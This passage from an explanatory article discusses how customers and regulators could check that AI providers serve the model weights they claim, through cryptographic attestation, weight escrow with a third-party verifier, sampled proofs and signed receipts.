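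Attestation also makes providers less flexible, because they have to publish a new hash with every update and can no longer quietly send requests to a smaller model when their machines are busy. It would expose honest mistakes too. If Anthropic had attested its services in August 2025, some of the misrouted requests might have failed the customer's check weeks before the company understood the fault. That would have helped customers, but it would also have given them evidence for refund claims.

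Song shows that if rounding prevents an honest provider from proving certain replies, the pattern of failures reveals information about the hidden calculation. A developer with valuable weights may therefore prefer to wait for a better system.

Resellers have less choice, because they can pass on a developer's proof only if the developer issues one. As long as few developers do, a shadow API that offers no proof looks the same as an honest reseller, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating. The evidence would be stronger if most competitors offered proofs at a similar price.

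### Weights held by a third party

A regulator or large customer could ask for less than a proof of every reply. One possibility is *weight escrow*, in which the developer deposits a copy of the weights with a trusted third party. Software buyers already make similar arrangements for source code. For models, the holder would act as the verifier:

1. The developer deposits the weights and publishes their hash. An evaluator tests the deposited copy, so that customers know what the hash refers to.
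2. The provider keeps the seed, settings and any hidden prompt for each reply, under a signature that fixes them when it sends the reply.
3. The customer later picks a random sample of its saved replies.
4. The third party reruns the model on those replies and tells the customer only whether they match.

This would extend Karvonen and colleagues' checks to closed models. The third party could often recognise even a 4-bit copy from one long reply, so 59 long replies would usually be enough to expose a provider that used a substitute model for a random 5 per cent of requests.

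A buyer could also demand cryptographic proofs of a small random share of past replies. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one reply in 1,000 would add at most 7 to 9 per cent to the provider's computing. The provider would still have to serve the whole-number version of the model to everyone, because it could not know which replies the buyer would choose.

A contract could at least require the provider to sign each reply together with the hash of the weights it used. Song objects that such a receipt comes from the party under suspicion, and a dishonest provider could sign a false one. But if the buyer later found a mismatch by other means, the receipt would show exactly which weights the provider had claimed to use, which a court cannot easily establish from a model's name.

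The main objection to escrow is the risk of theft, because the weights of a leading closed model are very valuable and each extra copy is another target. The third party could instead work on an isolated machine inside the developer's data centre. The third party would control the machine and check the hash of the weights, while the developer would stop anyone from taking the file out.
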